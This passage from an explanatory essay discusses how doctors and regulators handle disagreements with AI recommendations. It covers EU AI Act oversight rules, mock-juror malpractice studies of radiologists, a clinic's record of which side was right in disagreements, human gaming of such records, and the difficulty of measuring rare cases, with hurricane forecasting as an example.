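Staff also respond to what regulators and courts might do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. It doesn't mention the tendency to reject correct output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and a record of who was right in past disagreements would help them understand both. The article also requires that they be able to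 disregard or override the output, but auditors who treated frequent overrides as proof of good oversight would be rewarding under-reliance.

Doctors in the United States may face pressure in the other direction. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the condition than when it had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged the condition, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

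Experiments in the US suggest that jurors are more likely to blame doctors who reject AI recommendations, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Legal scholars had expected doctors to increase their liability by following an AI's advice to depart from standard care, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) describe in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Such liability would discourage doctors from using good advice. In some countries, court-appointed experts decide these questions, and they may judge differently from mock jurors.

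Fear of a lawsuit could reduce under-reliance, but it wouldn't help doctors tell right advice from wrong. If the clinic's staff accepted the machine's answer in all 130 disagreements, they would be right 69% of the time. That is better than keeping their own answers, but worse than the 74% they would get from using a different default for each type of lesion. They would also follow the machine on unusual lesions, where it was right in only 12 of 30 disagreements. Similarly, the judges followed detention recommendations more often before an election, with little change in misconduct.

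The pressure is also uneven, because a patient with a missed cancer has much more reason to sue than one who had an unnecessary scan. Doctors therefore have a reason to act when an AI flags a problem but little reason to accept its result when it finds none. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that doctors will order extra scans and tests to protect themselves, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

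A good record of the AI's performance could protect doctors who disagree with it for sound reasons. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they saw the AI's error rate. A doctor at the clinic could show that the AI had been wrong in 18 of 30 disagreements about unusual lesions. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the risk of being found at fault, so recording a first opinion and then taking a second look might help in court as well as in the clinic.

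### Late outcomes, gaming and rare cases

A clinic may not learn for years whether a lesion was dangerous, and by then it will probably be using a different model. If it has stored its old cases, it can run the current model on them as their outcomes arrive. It can also ask a panel of specialists for a provisional answer, as the X-ray researchers did, and replace that answer once the outcome is known. Neither method helps much if the clinic's patients have changed, for instance if it now sees younger people.

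People can also manipulate the record. A doctor who wants to agree with the machine might look at its answer before entering a "first" opinion, and one who dislikes it might put extra effort into the cases in the independent sample. Software can prevent the first by hiding the machine's answer until the doctor has submitted an opinion. The second is harder to prevent, though doctors can't single out the sampled cases if the clinic identifies them only afterwards. Doctors would also have less reason to cheat if the clinic used the record to set defaults and not to rank them.

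Performance targets can mislead even when nobody cheats. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's target for its average error in two-day forecasts of Atlantic storm intensity was 10 knots, but the error was 13.7 knots. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this mainly to an unusually high share of storms that strengthened very quickly. A manager judged on that target would have had a reason to leave those storms out of the average, although they are among the most important to predict.

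Rare cases are the hardest to measure. If a machine makes no mistakes in 30 cases of a rare type, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Repeated forecasts of one storm are also not independent, so the 59 five-day Atlantic track forecasts in the 2025 comparison contain less information than forecasts of 59 separate storms would. The next season had only one Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

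Combining data from several years or organisations gives a larger sample. The center pooled three seasons to study storms that strengthened rapidly and found that in the Atlantic its official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. But a new model can't have a three-year record, and an old one may be retired before its record is complete.

Some events are too dangerous to wait for enough cases to measure a system's performance. For example, aviation authorities could use their knowledge of how TCAS works, without a tally of collisions, to justify requiring pilots to obey it when a controller contradicts it.
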